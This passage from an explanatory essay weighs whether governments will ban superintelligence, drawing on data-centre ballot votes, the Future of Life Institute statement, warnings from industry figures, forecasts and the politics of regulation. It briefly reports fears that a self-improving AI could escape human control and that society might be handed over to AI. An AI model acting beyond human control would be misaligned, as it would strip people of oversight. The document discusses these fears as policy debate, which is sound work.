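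People had local reasons for voting this way. In Ohio they worried about electricity bills, noise, water use and officials' secrecy, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). These concerns have little to do with superintelligence. Several measures apply only to large sites, such as those using more than 25 megawatts, National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports. A town that blocks a data centre also does nothing to prevent superintelligence if the company builds in the next county.

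The votes could still slow AI by accident, because computing power becomes scarcer and more expensive if enough places refuse. That would restrict AI in practice, but because of household bills rather than basic rights. It would also take a long time, since WVXU expects the Ohio projects that already have permits to go ahead mostly as planned.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known call for a prohibition is the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, dated 22 October 2025 in Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). It calls for the ban to remain until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The statement has since gathered 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, according to the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*.

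The signatories, who have little else in common, include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired head of the American armed forces, a papal adviser on AI and Prince Harry. This breadth makes it hard to dismiss the demand as one party's, but it doesn't show that ordinary voters agree, because the signatories are self-selected.

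The statement also comes closer than most calls for a ban to arguing from basic rights. Its introduction lists "losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity, and control" among the dangers, alongside unemployment, extinction and threats to national security. One signatory, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, used to be the UN's human-rights chief. Another, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, called creating superintelligent machines "immoral" as well as dangerous.

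Supporters disagree about how strict the demand is. Hardin reports that Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher who signed, described it as only a requirement for adequate safety measures, not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thought a reasonable version might barely affect AI companies for the next few years. A government that thought superintelligence was close would have to be stricter.

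### Warnings from inside the companies

Company leaders mostly ask for slower development, not a ban. Dario Amodei called for a joint slowdown in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed it was time to pace AI development, according to The Blaze. Employees had used similar language in a July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

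Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the plan to deter superintelligence by sabotage, now runs Meta's AI laboratory. On 22 November he wrote that superintelligence was "arriving" and that he could hardly imagine people controlling an AI that improved itself without limits. He opposed a "handover" of society to AI and asked the industry to change course, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He did not say that Meta would slow down or that governments should intervene, an omission the Berkeley statistician Will Fithian complained about in Common Dreams.

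The table separates the main demands.

| Who | What they ask for | What it would mean for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the Statement | A ban until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it | Illegal until then |
| Amodei | Outside checks and a slower pace, agreed between companies and countries | It probably arrives later |
| Wang | A change of course by the whole industry | Unclear |
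| Fithian | An immediate stop to training new leading models, and a deal with China | On hold while people decide what to do |

Wang was responding to a claim that an Anthropic mathematician and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers from 1859. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* reports that independent mathematicians think the proof is almost certainly valid. Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’* reports that Musk went further and wrote "Welcome to the Singularity". A proof by a person and a machine together is remarkable, but it doesn't show that technical progress has escaped human control.

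Some current and former AI company staff give much darker warnings. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said the risk from present models is low, but put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to Common Dreams. Geoffrey Hinton, who used to work at Google, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity.

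In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and her colleagues, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. This too is an opinion rather than a measurement, but it suggests that the loudest warnings come from the more worried part of the field.

Critics also suspect commercial motives. A company that calls its product dangerous also tells investors that the product is powerful, and a large company can afford safety rules that might ruin a small one. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of spreading fear to get regulation that would suit it. Wang's follow-up post, quoted in ETV Bharat, praises Mark Zuckerberg for asking AI companies to use most of their computing power to serve customers instead of developing self-improving AI, but serving customers is also how Meta makes money.

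Profit is a less plausible motive for insiders who resign. Common Dreams reports that Jonathan Richard Schwarz, a former Google DeepMind scientist, left after seven years and rejected offers from other AI companies. Self-interest also explains a call for licensing better than a call for a ban, because a ban would stop the companies critics suspect most from building their most valuable product.

### Forecasts of government action

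Forecasters seem to have paid much more attention to when advanced AI will arrive than to whether governments will stop it. The Future of Life Institute survey provides some indirect evidence on the second question, since about half of the respondents expected companies to develop advanced AI quickly with minimal safeguards, although hardly anyone wanted that.

The response to an earlier call for a pause also gives some reason to doubt that governments will act. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a pause if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no government imposed the pause.

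A useful forecast has to specify what counts as a restriction. To test the prediction about basic rights, forecasters would also need to ask why the government acted.

The chance that a ban comes in time also depends on how fast AI advances. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year there is a 5% chance of an effective ban and a 20% chance that somebody builds superintelligence. The chance that the ban comes first is then 5 ÷ (5 + 20), or 20%. If a serious accident doubled the yearly chance of a ban, that figure would rise to 33%. If technical progress instead slowed so that the yearly chance of superintelligence was only 5%, it would rise to 50%. So a slowdown makes a later ban more likely, even if the people asking for the slowdown don't want a ban.

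### Why majority support often fails to become law

The share of Americans who say the government is not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University (2026). But a government can respond with a law that requires AI testing. Most voters prefer safety standards to a ban when given the choice, so a parliament that passed only the standards would arguably be doing what they asked.

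Voters choose candidates for many reasons, so someone who supports a ban may still vote for a candidate who opposes it if they agree on taxes or abortion. The Los Angeles Times reports that few Americans think either main party is better at handling AI, so neither party can count on gaining many votes from the issue.

The costs of a ban would fall on a few rich companies, which have strong reason to fight it, while its benefits would be spread across everyone. In September, Musk agreed with Amodei about pacing AI, but he spent $474 million on the midterms, backing Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that AI companies put millions of dollars into both sides of Ohio races.

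Technology companies and their allies lost the data-centre votes almost everywhere, despite outspending local campaigners by about 100 to 1, according to one group's estimate reported by Mother Jones. Voters decided those measures directly, and citizens had started more than half of them. The United States has no national referendum, so a ban on superintelligence would have to go through Congress, where a company needs to persuade only a few key members to block a bill.

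Maine's legislature voted to pause data centre construction until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill, according to MultiState. In November three places in Maine approved their own six-month moratoriums. Towns can do this because they control local building, but they have no similar power over what an AI company trains elsewhere.
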